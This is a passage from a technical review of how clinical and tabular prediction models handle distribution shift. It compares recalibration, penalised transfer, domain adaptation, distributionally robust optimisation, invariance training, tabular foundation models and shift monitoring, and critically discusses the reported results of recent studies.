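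Analysts can also choose an update with a closed testing procedure, which uses significance tests to find the simplest update that fits about as well as a full refit. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (2021), neither this procedure nor routine refitting ever outperformed recalibration, and both often needed much more data to match it. In *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, the procedure selected a refit, although the updates differed little in measured performance.

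### Shrinking towards the old coefficients

The refits in the suicide study used a ridge penalty, which pulls coefficients towards zero. Penalised transfer pulls them towards the source model's coefficients instead:

target coefficients = source coefficients + Θ

The analyst uses target data to estimate a correction Θ to the source model, with a penalty on the size of Θ. A very strong penalty leaves the source model unchanged, and no penalty is equivalent to refitting the whole model on the target data. The method closely resembles Bayesian borrowing with a prior centred on the source coefficients.

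In the running example, A's model has an intercept of −2.20 and a coefficient of 1.79 for being in the high-risk group. For B the right values are −1.39 and 0.98, so Θ is 0.81 for the intercept and −0.81 for the coefficient. If the penalty halved both corrections, the model would predict 14% for the low-risk group and 40% for the high-risk group. The low-risk prediction would move towards the true value and the high-risk prediction would stay correct, whereas intercept recalibration would make the high-risk prediction wrong.

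Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Transfer Learning for Survival Risk Stratification in Data-Sparse Clinical Cohorts*, apply this idea to several outcomes at once. Their method, CORE-Cox, first fits Cox models for nine related outcomes in a large source cohort. The nine sets of coefficients must be combinations of a few shared patterns, since diseases such as diabetes and heart failure have many risk factors in common. The method then holds these coefficients fixed and estimates a penalised correction from the target cohort.

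| | UK Biobank | MIMIC-IV intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 150,093 White or European participants | 15,997 White patients |
| Target | 2,534 Asian participants | 672 Asian patients |
| Mean C-index, ordinary Cox model on target data | 0.733 | 0.628 |
| Mean C-index, CORE-Cox | 0.766 | 0.658 |

CORE-Cox was compared with seven alternatives. Three were Cox models fitted only to the target data, one ordinary, one with a lasso penalty and one with a ridge penalty. Three methods shared patterns across outcomes, one using the target data, one the source data and one both pooled. The last corrected the source coefficients for one outcome at a time. In UK Biobank, CORE-Cox had the highest mean C-index for all nine outcomes. In MIMIC-IV, it beat the ordinary Cox model for eight of nine outcomes, all except stroke.

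Pooling the data and using the source model directly were competitive for some outcomes, but did worse than training on the target data alone for others, including type 2 diabetes in UK Biobank and hypertensive kidney disease in MIMIC-IV.

The main reported gains of about 0.03 are relative to an unpenalised Cox model, which is a weak baseline in a small cohort. The MIMIC-IV outcomes are diagnoses recorded during the same hospital stay. A patient with a discharge code for type 2 diabetes almost certainly had the disease on arrival, so the model partly identifies existing illness.

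CORE-Cox also hasn't been shown to give calibrated absolute risks, because Yu and colleagues assessed only how well it ranks people by risk. A hospital would still have to estimate the baseline risk from its own patients and check the resulting predictions.

### Negative transfer

Negative transfer occurs when information from another population makes a target model worse than one built on target data alone. Whether this happens depends on how much target data there is, as well as on how different the populations are. Suppose a hospital pools its patients from B with 1,000 people from A and estimates one event rate for each risk group. If it has 50 patients from B, pooling lowers the typical error from 8.9 percentage points to 6.7, but if it has 200, pooling raises the error from 4.5 to 6.2.

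*Transfer learning enhances clinical utility of polygenic scores* (2026) varies the genetic similarity between the source and target traits. A polygenic score predicts a trait from many genetic variants. In simulations with 300 people in the target cohort, a score from a large study of a related trait predicted very well when the two traits had nearly the same genetic basis, and was useless when they shared none. The paper's method relies less on that score as the genetic correlation falls, and at zero correlation it predicts about as well as a score built from the target data alone. The method needs a value for the correlation, but a wrong value reduced its accuracy only modestly.

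With several candidate sources, an analyst can try to exclude the harmful ones. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TransSurv*, do this for models that predict cancer survival from the activity of more than 16,000 genes:

1. For each candidate source, fit a preliminary Cox model in which the source's gene effects equal the target's plus a set of differences.
2. Add up the absolute differences. A smaller total means that the source is more compatible with the target.
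3. Add sources in order of compatibility for as long as this improves a selection criterion on the target's training data.
4. Fit the target and the retained sources together, with penalties on the shared gene effects and on each source's differences.

The effects of clinical variables such as age stay separate for each cohort. The table shows the mean C-index in held-out target patients over 20 random splits. The kidney trial compared treatments for metastatic cancer, and patients in the Shanghai cohort had triple-negative breast cancer. The other five cohorts come from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour data. MetaSurv and the "unscreened transfer" model both borrow from other cohorts without checking whether those cohorts are compatible.

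| Target cohort | Target data only | Pooling | MetaSurv | Unscreened transfer | TransSurv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney trial | 0.609 | 0.609 | 0.605 | 0.641 | 0.652 |
| Kidney | 0.688 | – | 0.638 | 0.697 | 0.736 |
| Breast | 0.713 | – | 0.751 | 0.769 | 0.774 |
| Cervix | 0.682 | – | 0.687 | 0.677 | 0.715 |
| Lung | 0.590 | – | 0.509 | 0.600 | 0.615 |
| Ovary | 0.589 | – | 0.554 | 0.591 | 0.592 |
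| Shanghai breast | 0.700 | 0.703 | 0.657 | 0.692 | 0.727 |

MetaSurv did worse than a model trained only on target data in five of the seven cohorts, and unscreened transfer did worse in two. TransSurv did not do worse on average in any cohort. Its lead is less certain than the consistent ranking suggests, because its C-index had a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.10 across splits, and the splits reuse the same patients.

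Screening can't explain all of the gain. In the kidney trial, screening rejected patients with stage I tumours in every split, which makes sense for a target population with metastatic cancer. In the Shanghai analysis, it kept both candidate sources every time, so the advantage over pooling must have come from the way TransSurv combines cohorts. The target-only model there was also at a disadvantage because it used only genes measured in all three cohorts. Using all the genes measured in the target cohort raised its C-index by 0.016, which reduces TransSurv's lead from 0.027 to 0.011.

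Qu and colleagues did not make calibration a main outcome because absolute risk also depends on baseline hazards, treatment and follow-up, which differed between the datasets. Their results therefore have the same limitation as those of CORE-Cox.

### Sepsis prediction in three intensive-care datasets

*Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of adapting a model as the amount of local data grew. The study used 216,536 intensive-care stays from three datasets: HiRID, from one Swiss hospital (sepsis developed in 6.3% of stays); MIMIC-IV, from one American hospital (5.2%); and eICU, from many American hospitals (4.6%). The models were neural networks that predicted sepsis six hours ahead.

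The researchers compared 48 measurements that change over time, such as heart rate and laboratory results. They summarised each by its mean, variance, minimum and maximum during a stay, then applied Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests. They also counted the measurements that differed by at least half a standard deviation (a medium-sized difference).

| Pair of datasets | Significant on all four summaries | Medium or large difference |
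|---|---|---|
| HiRID and MIMIC-IV | 18 | 18 |
| HiRID and eICU | 19 | 16 |
| MIMIC-IV and eICU | 29 | 7 |

The two American datasets had the highest number of statistically significant differences but the fewest large ones. Because significance depends on sample size and these are the two largest datasets, the right-hand column is a better guide to how far apart the datasets are.

Models were much less useful when the researchers applied them to the new population unchanged. The table compares the AUCs of a convolutional network, the type that transferred slightly better than the others, with those of networks trained only on local data.

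| Source and target | Source model, unchanged | Local model, 5% of local data | Local model, 10% | Local model, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV to HiRID | 0.676 | 0.567 | 0.679 | 0.748 |
| eICU to HiRID | 0.689 | 0.567 | 0.679 | 0.748 |
| HiRID to MIMIC-IV | 0.665 | 0.523 | 0.686 | 0.750 |
| HiRID to eICU | 0.610 | 0.624 | 0.630 | 0.702 |

For HiRID and MIMIC-IV, the outside model was much better than a local network trained on 5% of the data (about 1,200 and 2,600 stays, respectively). With 10%, the local network performed about as well as the outside model. eICU was harder to predict for every model, so part of the low AUC there is due to the patients rather than the transfer.

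Tranchellini and colleagues then tested several ways of using both datasets. Fine-tuning updates only the network's final layers. Retraining starts from the source model's weights and updates all of them. Fusion training pools the two datasets. Supervised domain adaptation also uses both, but adds a penalty for differences between the network's internal features in the two populations:

total loss = source loss + target loss + λ × distance between features

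The distance was either MMD or CORAL, which compares how the features vary together. The best strategy depended on the number of local stays.

| Local stays | Best strategy across three types of network |
|---|---|
| Up to 8,000 | Retraining, followed by pooling |
| 8,000 to 32,000 | Domain adaptation |
| More than 32,000 | Pooling by AUC; local data alone by precision-recall |

Fine-tuning, the usual choice in earlier work, consistently did worse than the leading methods. With little local data, retraining and pooling improved the AUC by up to 14% over fine-tuning or the unchanged model. With a medium amount, domain adaptation improved the AUC by 3–8% over fine-tuning and retraining, and its results varied least. For the convolutional network alone, retraining was best with both small and large amounts of local data.

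Even a "small" dataset of 8,000 stays includes roughly 370 to 500 cases at these sepsis rates, far more than many hospitals have. Tranchellini and colleagues suggest that a hospital with about 1,000 local cases and controls use domain adaptation, but they rank retraining higher at that size.

The result for large hospitals rests on a narrow comparison. Only MIMIC-IV and eICU had more than 32,000 training stays, and both were paired with HiRID, the smallest dataset, as the source, so the study can't show whether a large hospital would gain from a source dataset larger than its own. The study also used a single random seed, and some local models got slightly worse with more data, so differences of about 0.01 in AUC mean little.

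The study measured ranking but not calibration. Its training procedure gave extra weight to sepsis cases, which tends to push predicted probabilities above the true risks. A hospital that wanted to act on a predicted probability of sepsis would have to recalibrate even the best of these models.

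## Worst-case training, invariance training and stronger general-purpose models

The updates in the previous section need records from the target population, which a developer who publishes a model for any hospital to use does not have. Such a developer can train the model to perform well across a range of possible populations, or penalise it for behaving differently across the cohorts already available. Alternatively, the developer can ignore shift during training and pick the strongest ordinary model.

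### Training for the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the average loss in the source population. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the highest average loss over a whole set of populations:

min over f of [ max over Q in the set of E_Q(L) ]

Here f is the model, L is its loss, and E_Q is the average over population Q. The set, called the ambiguity set, usually contains every distribution within a radius ε of the training data. A radius of zero gives ordinary training.

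*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) explains the appeal of worst-case training: if the set of distributions it considers includes the true target, the model's loss on the target can't exceed the worst-case loss minimised in training. But the developer has to choose the set's radius without knowing the target. A small radius may leave the target out, while a large one makes training account for populations that will never occur. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) also defends the worst-case criterion with evidence that many people dislike not knowing the odds. That may justify caution in decisions, but it doesn't show that the resulting models predict better.

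Versions of DRO differ mainly in how they define the set. The chi-squared version limits how far people's weights w can move from 1, by requiring that the average of (w − 1)² is at most ε. As long as no weight would have to be negative, the worst-case loss is

average loss + √(ε × variance of the loss)

so this version penalises models that do much worse for some people than for others. Suppose only the mix of risk groups in cohort A can change. The model that predicts 10% and 40% has an average loss of 0.12, and the variance between the groups' expected losses is 0.0036. A radius of 1 gives a worst case of 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.18, which is the loss under B's mix with A's risks. It is a large radius, since weights this uneven halve Kish's effective sample size.

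The CVaR version (conditional value at risk) minimises the average loss over the worst-predicted share of the data, such as the worst quarter. The best predictions depend on whether risk group alone determines who is in that quarter or whether the outcome also does. If only risk group does, the best predictions for A are still 10% and 40%. If the outcome also does, the worst quarter may contain mostly people whose outcomes contradicted the model. The best prediction is then 50% for everyone, which would make the model useless in A, B and almost anywhere else.

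Wasserstein versions can also change the records themselves, for example by making everyone slightly older. Group DRO needs no radius, because the developer names some groups and the set contains every mixture of them.

### Group DRO on cohort A

Suppose a model for cohort A does not use risk group as an input and makes the same prediction for everyone, but the developer knows each person's group during training. Ordinary training minimises 0.8 × (loss in the low-risk group) + 0.2 × (loss in the high-risk group). Group DRO minimises the larger of the two losses, so the groups' sizes no longer matter.

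| Objective | Prediction | Loss, low-risk | Loss, high-risk | Average loss in A | Average loss in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16% | 0.094 | 0.298 | 0.134 | 0.243 |
| Group DRO | 40% | 0.180 | 0.240 | 0.192 | 0.224 |
| Group DRO on excess loss | 25% | 0.113 | 0.263 | 0.143 | 0.223 |

Group DRO does better in B, where most people are at high risk, but considerably worse in A. It fits only the high-risk group, because an event with a 40% chance is hard to predict and that group's loss is larger than the other group's at any prediction below 50%. The method in the bottom row subtracts the lowest achievable loss in each group before comparing the groups. This gives slightly better results in B and a much smaller decline in A, but the developer has to estimate those lowest losses.

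If the model includes risk group as a predictor, group DRO helps little. The high-risk group's loss can't fall below 0.24, and the low-risk group's loss stays below that for any prediction up to 48%. The objective therefore gives the same score to a correct prediction of 10% for low-risk people and a badly wrong one of 45%.

### Penalising differences between cohorts

Invariance training fits a model to several source cohorts and penalizes it for behaving differently across them, in the hope that patterns that hold in all of these cohorts will also hold in the next one. It applies the idea behind invariance-based variable selection to the features a neural network learns instead of to a list of variables.

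Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, looks for features whose best relation to the outcome is the same in every cohort. Its practical version multiplies the model's output by a number w and minimises

Σ R_e + λ Σ (dR_e/dw at w = 1)²

where R_e is the average loss in cohort e and both sums run over the cohorts. The derivative measures whether scaling all the outputs up or down would improve the fit in that cohort. For the model that predicts 10% and 40%, it is zero in A, where the predictions are right, and negative in B, where slightly higher predictions would reduce the loss. With only risk group available, no choice of features removes the problem, since low-risk people have different risks in the two cohorts. Adding smoking could remove it.

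Risk extrapolation (REx) penalises differences in the loss itself. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, describe it as group DRO with weights that can go outside the usual 0 to 1 range. For example, the model's loss is 0.120 in A and 0.212 in B, so weights of −0.5 and 1.5 give a loss of 0.258. This is as if the next cohort might differ from A in the same direction as B, but by 50% more. A common, simpler version minimises the total loss plus λ times the variance of the losses.

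That penalty can do harm when some cohorts are harder to predict than others. Even a perfect model has a higher loss in B than in A. With a very large λ, the best way to equalise the losses is to predict 49% for low-risk people and 40% for high-risk people. This doubles the loss in A and also raises it in B, to 0.242 in both cohorts.

The domain-adversarial, CORAL and MMD methods described earlier aim for feature alignment, which means giving a network's internal features similar distributions in every cohort. If the features have exactly the same distribution in A and B, so do the predictions, and therefore their average. But the event rates are 16% and 32%, so the average prediction would be at least 8 percentage points off in one cohort.

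A single cohort provides no variance between losses to penalise and no other cohort to align the features with, and IRM's penalty then only penalises errors in the overall scale of the predictions. As with variable selection, the cohorts also have to differ in the same way that future populations will.

### What the benchmarks found

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) was the first large comparison, with 19 methods tested on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. The table shows how much accuracy the best ordinary tree-based model lost on some of these tasks.

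| Prediction | What differs in the target | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Student's next answer is correct | School | 34.5 |
| Borrower repays a home-equity loan | Estimated credit risk | 22.6 |
| Public health insurance | Disability | 14.5 |
| Death in hospital after intensive care | Type of insurance | 6.3 |
| Readmission of a diabetic patient | Source of admission | 5.9 |
| Income of at least $56,000 | Region | 1.3 |

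These losses don't show how large shifts usually are, because the researchers kept only tasks where tuned models lost a significant amount of accuracy.

The methods included chi-squared, CVaR and group DRO, IRM, REx and three kinds of feature alignment. None consistently beat XGBoost, LightGBM or CatBoost, three widely used tree-based methods. The robust methods tended to have smaller shift gaps because they were less accurate on source data, not because they were more accurate on target data. Methods designed for label shift often lowered accuracy on both. The invariance methods could be tried on only ten of the tasks, since the other five had a single training population.

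The comparison with trees is somewhat unfair to the robust methods because the researchers applied them only to a basic neural network, which may account for some of the difference. However, a few exploratory tests that combined robust losses with better networks didn't change the overall result. The researchers also tuned every method by its accuracy on source data, which tends to favour settings close to ordinary training, but a developer with no target data could hardly do otherwise.

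Specialised methods also failed to consistently beat ordinary training in two other benchmarks, which Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) summarise in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*. Wild-Tab tested ten methods on three large regression datasets, and Wild-Time tested 13 on shifts over time, mostly outside tabular data.

The 2023 comparison by Liu and colleagues covered 22 methods, including some that rebalance the data or enforce fairness between groups, which did about as well as ordinary XGBoost. DRO's results varied a lot with its settings, and the ranking of methods changed from one pair of populations to the next. Tree ensembles were competitive but also lost a lot of accuracy in the target populations.

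Even a small validation sample from the target population can help with tuning; Liu and colleagues found that it "goes a long way". When the shift is over time, a developer can get a similar sample by holding out the most recent records. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) notes that the creators of another benchmark, TabReD, recommend splitting data by date for this reason.

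### Why DRO disappoints, and what its defenders reply

Namkoong, who co-authored Liu and colleagues' comparison and has developed several DRO methods, offers an explanation based on about 10,000 DRO models trained on US census data. The type of model had the largest effect on accuracy in other states, and trees were by far the most accurate. The effect of the ambiguity set was inconsistent, as a choice that helped to predict public health insurance didn't necessarily help to predict income. DRO didn't reliably improve performance even in the worst state, which is its goal.

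The main problem was that the worst-case populations did not look like real ones. Namkoong and colleagues trained tree-based models on the worst case constructed by a KL-divergence version of DRO. In the health insurance task, accuracy in the worst of 50 states improved, but overall accuracy in the target states dropped a lot. The CVaR example above shows how this can happen. A set of populations that allows any change in the outcomes includes some in which nothing the model has learned is true.

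Namkoong blames the way researchers choose ambiguity sets, which they base more on mathematical convenience than on knowledge of real shifts. The proposed alternative is to study the shift first and then let only the relevant variables change. In one case, the team trained on people under 25, tested on older people, and allowed shifts only in the covariates that differed most between the age groups. The results depended heavily on which variables the team selected, which supports the claim that the set matters but also means that a poor guess would hurt performance. The team made the selection using the older people's covariates, which a developer preparing for an unknown population wouldn't have.

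Combining several sets does not always help. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) compares a set based on known averages with one based on known histograms. The two sets failed for complementary reasons, and which one was better depended on the sample size. With 6,000 or more records, a method that averaged their two worst cases did worse than either set alone.

Another defence is that DRO has lacked usable software. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *DRO*, which introduces a free library with 14 versions of DRO that can run from ten to over a thousand times faster than basic implementations. Namkoong is also a co-author. Missing software can explain why few people use DRO, but not why it did no better when researchers did use it. Liu, Wang and colleagues also note that the min-max problem can only be solved approximately for neural networks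 and ensembles of trees. Some of the poor benchmark results may therefore reflect the approximations.

DRO works best when the shift is simple to describe. Namkoong gives the example of an auto-complete service with a majority and a minority group of users. An ordinary model can serve the minority worse and worse over time, while DRO kept performance even. The developer in this example cares about the worst-off group for its own sake, which differs from a hospital's goal of accurate risk estimates for its own patients.

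### Does source accuracy predict target accuracy?

If robust training doesn't help, a developer might choose the model that does best on source data. TableShift supports this choice. It found a correlation of 0.81 between source and target accuracy across its tasks and methods, and concludes that improving a model on source data will probably improve it on target data too. Source accuracy and the change in the outcome rate together explained about 99% of the variation in target accuracy.

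The results of Liu and colleagues described earlier seem to contradict this. Within a single pair of populations, the relation was strong only where covariate shift dominated, and R² was as low as 0.04 elsewhere.

Both findings can be true because TableShift pools its tasks, and some tasks are easier than others in every population. These differences in difficulty can produce a strong trend across tasks even if source accuracy doesn't help you choose a model within any one task, as in this invented example.

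| | Source accuracy, model 1 | Target accuracy, model 1 | Source accuracy, model 2 | Target accuracy, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | 70% | 66% | 72% | 64% |
| Medium task | 80% | 76% | 82% | 74% |
| Easy task | 90% | 86% | 92% | 84% |

Across all six points, the correlation between source and target accuracy is 0.97, but within each task, the model with higher source accuracy has lower target accuracy. TableShift also includes only the best-tuned version of each method. These versions often have similar source accuracy, so most of the variation in its data is between tasks. Liu and colleagues included all the settings they tried and looked at each pair separately.

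A hospital choosing between models has one task and one target, so the result for single pairs is more relevant to it. Source accuracy is a reasonable guide if the hospital's patients differ from the source population mainly in case mix. Under strong concept shift, source accuracy is little help in choosing a model, although one that predicts poorly even on source data is still unlikely to be a good choice.

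### Tabular foundation models under shift

Both of these benchmarks predate most tabular foundation models. The best known of these models is TabPFN, a network pretrained on millions of synthetic datasets. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine tabular foundation models, without tuning, on three of TableShift's tasks: loan repayment, voting and raised blood lead in children. The AUC was 0.003 to 0.060 lower on target data than on source data.

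These gaps are in AUC, so they aren't comparable with the accuracy losses of up to 34 points in TableShift. In the loan task, the best tree model lost 22.6 points of accuracy, whereas the foundation models lost less AUC than in the blood lead task. The main change in the loan task is in the outcome rate, which can sharply reduce accuracy at a fixed cut-off while barely changing how borrowers are ranked. The small gaps are therefore not evidence that foundation models resist shift better than trees do.

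They are also uncertain. The source test set for loans has only 278 borrowers, which gives the AUC a standard error of at least 0.03. The source test set for blood lead has 1,476 children, but only about 43 have raised levels, so the standard error is about 0.04. All nine models are tested on the same records and share the same sampling error, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. Loza and colleagues also contradict themselves by stating that every model did worse on target data while reporting some negative gaps.

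Loza and colleagues conclude that pretraining on real data doesn't make a model more robust than pretraining on synthetic data. This is hard to accept because they count TabPFN and Google's TabFM as pretrained on real data. Kim and colleagues describe TabPFN as pretrained on synthetic data, and Loza and colleagues themselves describe TabFM that way.

### Pretraining on simulated shifts

An ordinary foundation model learns from synthetic datasets in which the labelled rows and the rows to predict come from the same distribution, so its pretraining never includes a shift. Helli and colleagues changed this for shifts over time. Their version of TabPFN works as follows:

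1. Generate a random network of causal links between variables, and use it to produce the rows of a synthetic dataset.
2. Let a second random network, which takes the date as its input, change the strength of some links. This can produce covariate shift, label shift, concept shift or a mixture.
3. Give the model labelled rows from earlier periods and train it to predict outcomes in later ones.
4. Repeat this for millions of datasets, so that the model learns to recognise a trend and continue it.

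On later periods in 18 small datasets, the model's accuracy was 0.744, compared with 0.688 for the strongest alternative, and its AUC was 0.832, compared with 0.786. It was also better calibrated. The alternatives included the original TabPFN, the main tree-based methods and the methods from Wild-Time. This is a much better result than DRO or invariance training achieved in the benchmarks, and it suggests that a model can learn to handle shifts if it has seen enough examples of them.

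However, eight of the 18 datasets were synthetic, and the model requires dated records from several periods. A hospital adopting a model from elsewhere faces a single change of site, which provides no trend over time to extrapolate.

Nguyen and colleagues later tested the same model on 14 other datasets. On target data, it was on average 1.4 points less accurate than the model it was meant to improve on, and 2.2 points less accurate where the shift was harmful. The test is somewhat unfair, because half of the datasets consist of features extracted from images or text and many of the shifts are not gradual changes over time. Still, the results show that pretraining on one kind of shift may not help with others.

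### Combining a foundation model with group DRO

Kim and colleagues obtained the most favourable recent results for DRO by applying it to foundation models. TabPFN compares each new person with the people in the labelled table and gives each labelled person an attention weight. The predicted probability of an event is the total weight on people who had it. In a simulation with two large groups and two small ones, only 23% of the attention for a typical person from a small group went to others from the same group, so the prediction mostly reflected people from other groups.

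The method sorts the training records by outcome, then clusters similar records within each outcome. It treats these clusters as the groups and minimises the loss on the worst one. It changes only 8,320 parameters (0.016% of the model), which control how the model distributes its attention. In the simulation, the share of attention on a person's own small group rose from 23% to 56%.

In the tests on real data, each group, such as women with high incomes, combined a personal attribute with the outcome. The table shows the accuracy.

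| | TabPFN | Ordinary fine-tuning | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five datasets: average over groups | 73.8% | 73.9% | 79.3% |
| Five datasets: worst group | 47.9% | 48.0% | 72.6% |
| Income, same state: worst group | 66.8% | 67.5% | 71.1% |
| Income, different state: worst group | 64.2% | 64.3% | 68.3% |
| Massachusetts to Michigan: worst group | 71.9% | 72.2% | 66.4% |

The gain of nearly 25 points on the five datasets came from the group DRO objective, which beat ordinary fine-tuning by at least 20 points whichever part of the network the researchers adjusted. Four other foundation models also improved, by 15 to 22 points. This seems to conflict with Namkoong's finding that the type of model matters more than the ambiguity set.

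How the researchers defined the groups probably explains much of the difference. Every group contains only people with the same outcome, so a model can raise its worst-group accuracy just by predicting the rarer outcome more often. With a cut-off of 50%, the model for cohort A predicts no event for anyone, so it is right for 84% of people overall but for none of those who have the event. Lowering the cut-off to 30% changes none of the predicted risks, but the model is then right for 50% of people with the event, 86% of those without it and 80% overall.

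The real results fit this explanation. The largest gain, 37 points, was in a bank marketing dataset in which few customers accepted the offer. Gains were much smaller when the researchers moved models between states, which is closer to the problem of a new target population. In one of the three moves, from Massachusetts to Michigan, group DRO lowered the worst group's accuracy by 5 points. The comparison measures accuracy rather than calibration, and a method that treats rare outcomes as if they were common would probably overestimate their risk.

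### Warning of harmful shifts

If no training method is reliably robust, a hospital needs to know when its model has stopped working. The monitor described earlier, which Nguyen and colleagues developed in November 2026, is meant to detect this in foundation models without using target outcomes. They tested it on TabPFN and a similar model, TabICL, using batches of 128 people. They counted an alarm as correct if the model's accuracy had fallen by more than about 4.8 points.

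| | Loss of accuracy (points) | Alarm rate, TabPFN | Alarm rate, TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 15.6 | 71% | 71% |
| Tumour images from a new hospital | 8.9 | 19% | 100% |
| Income | 3.1 | 2% | 58% |
| Diabetes readmission | −2.3 | 92% | 100% |

In six of the seven harmful shifts, all but heart disease, the monitor raised an alarm at least 99% of the time with at least one of the two models. But its performance could depend strongly on which model it monitored, and a hospital would not know in advance which one it would work with. For diabetes readmission, the monitor raised an alarm almost every time, although the model had become slightly more accurate.

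The researchers chose one of the monitor's settings separately for each dataset, using data from the shifted population. A hospital couldn't do this before a shift occurred, and the theoretical limit on false alarms doesn't cover a setting chosen this way. The researchers report that a fixed setting gave similar average results. Pure label shift and pure concept shift are outside the monitor's scope.
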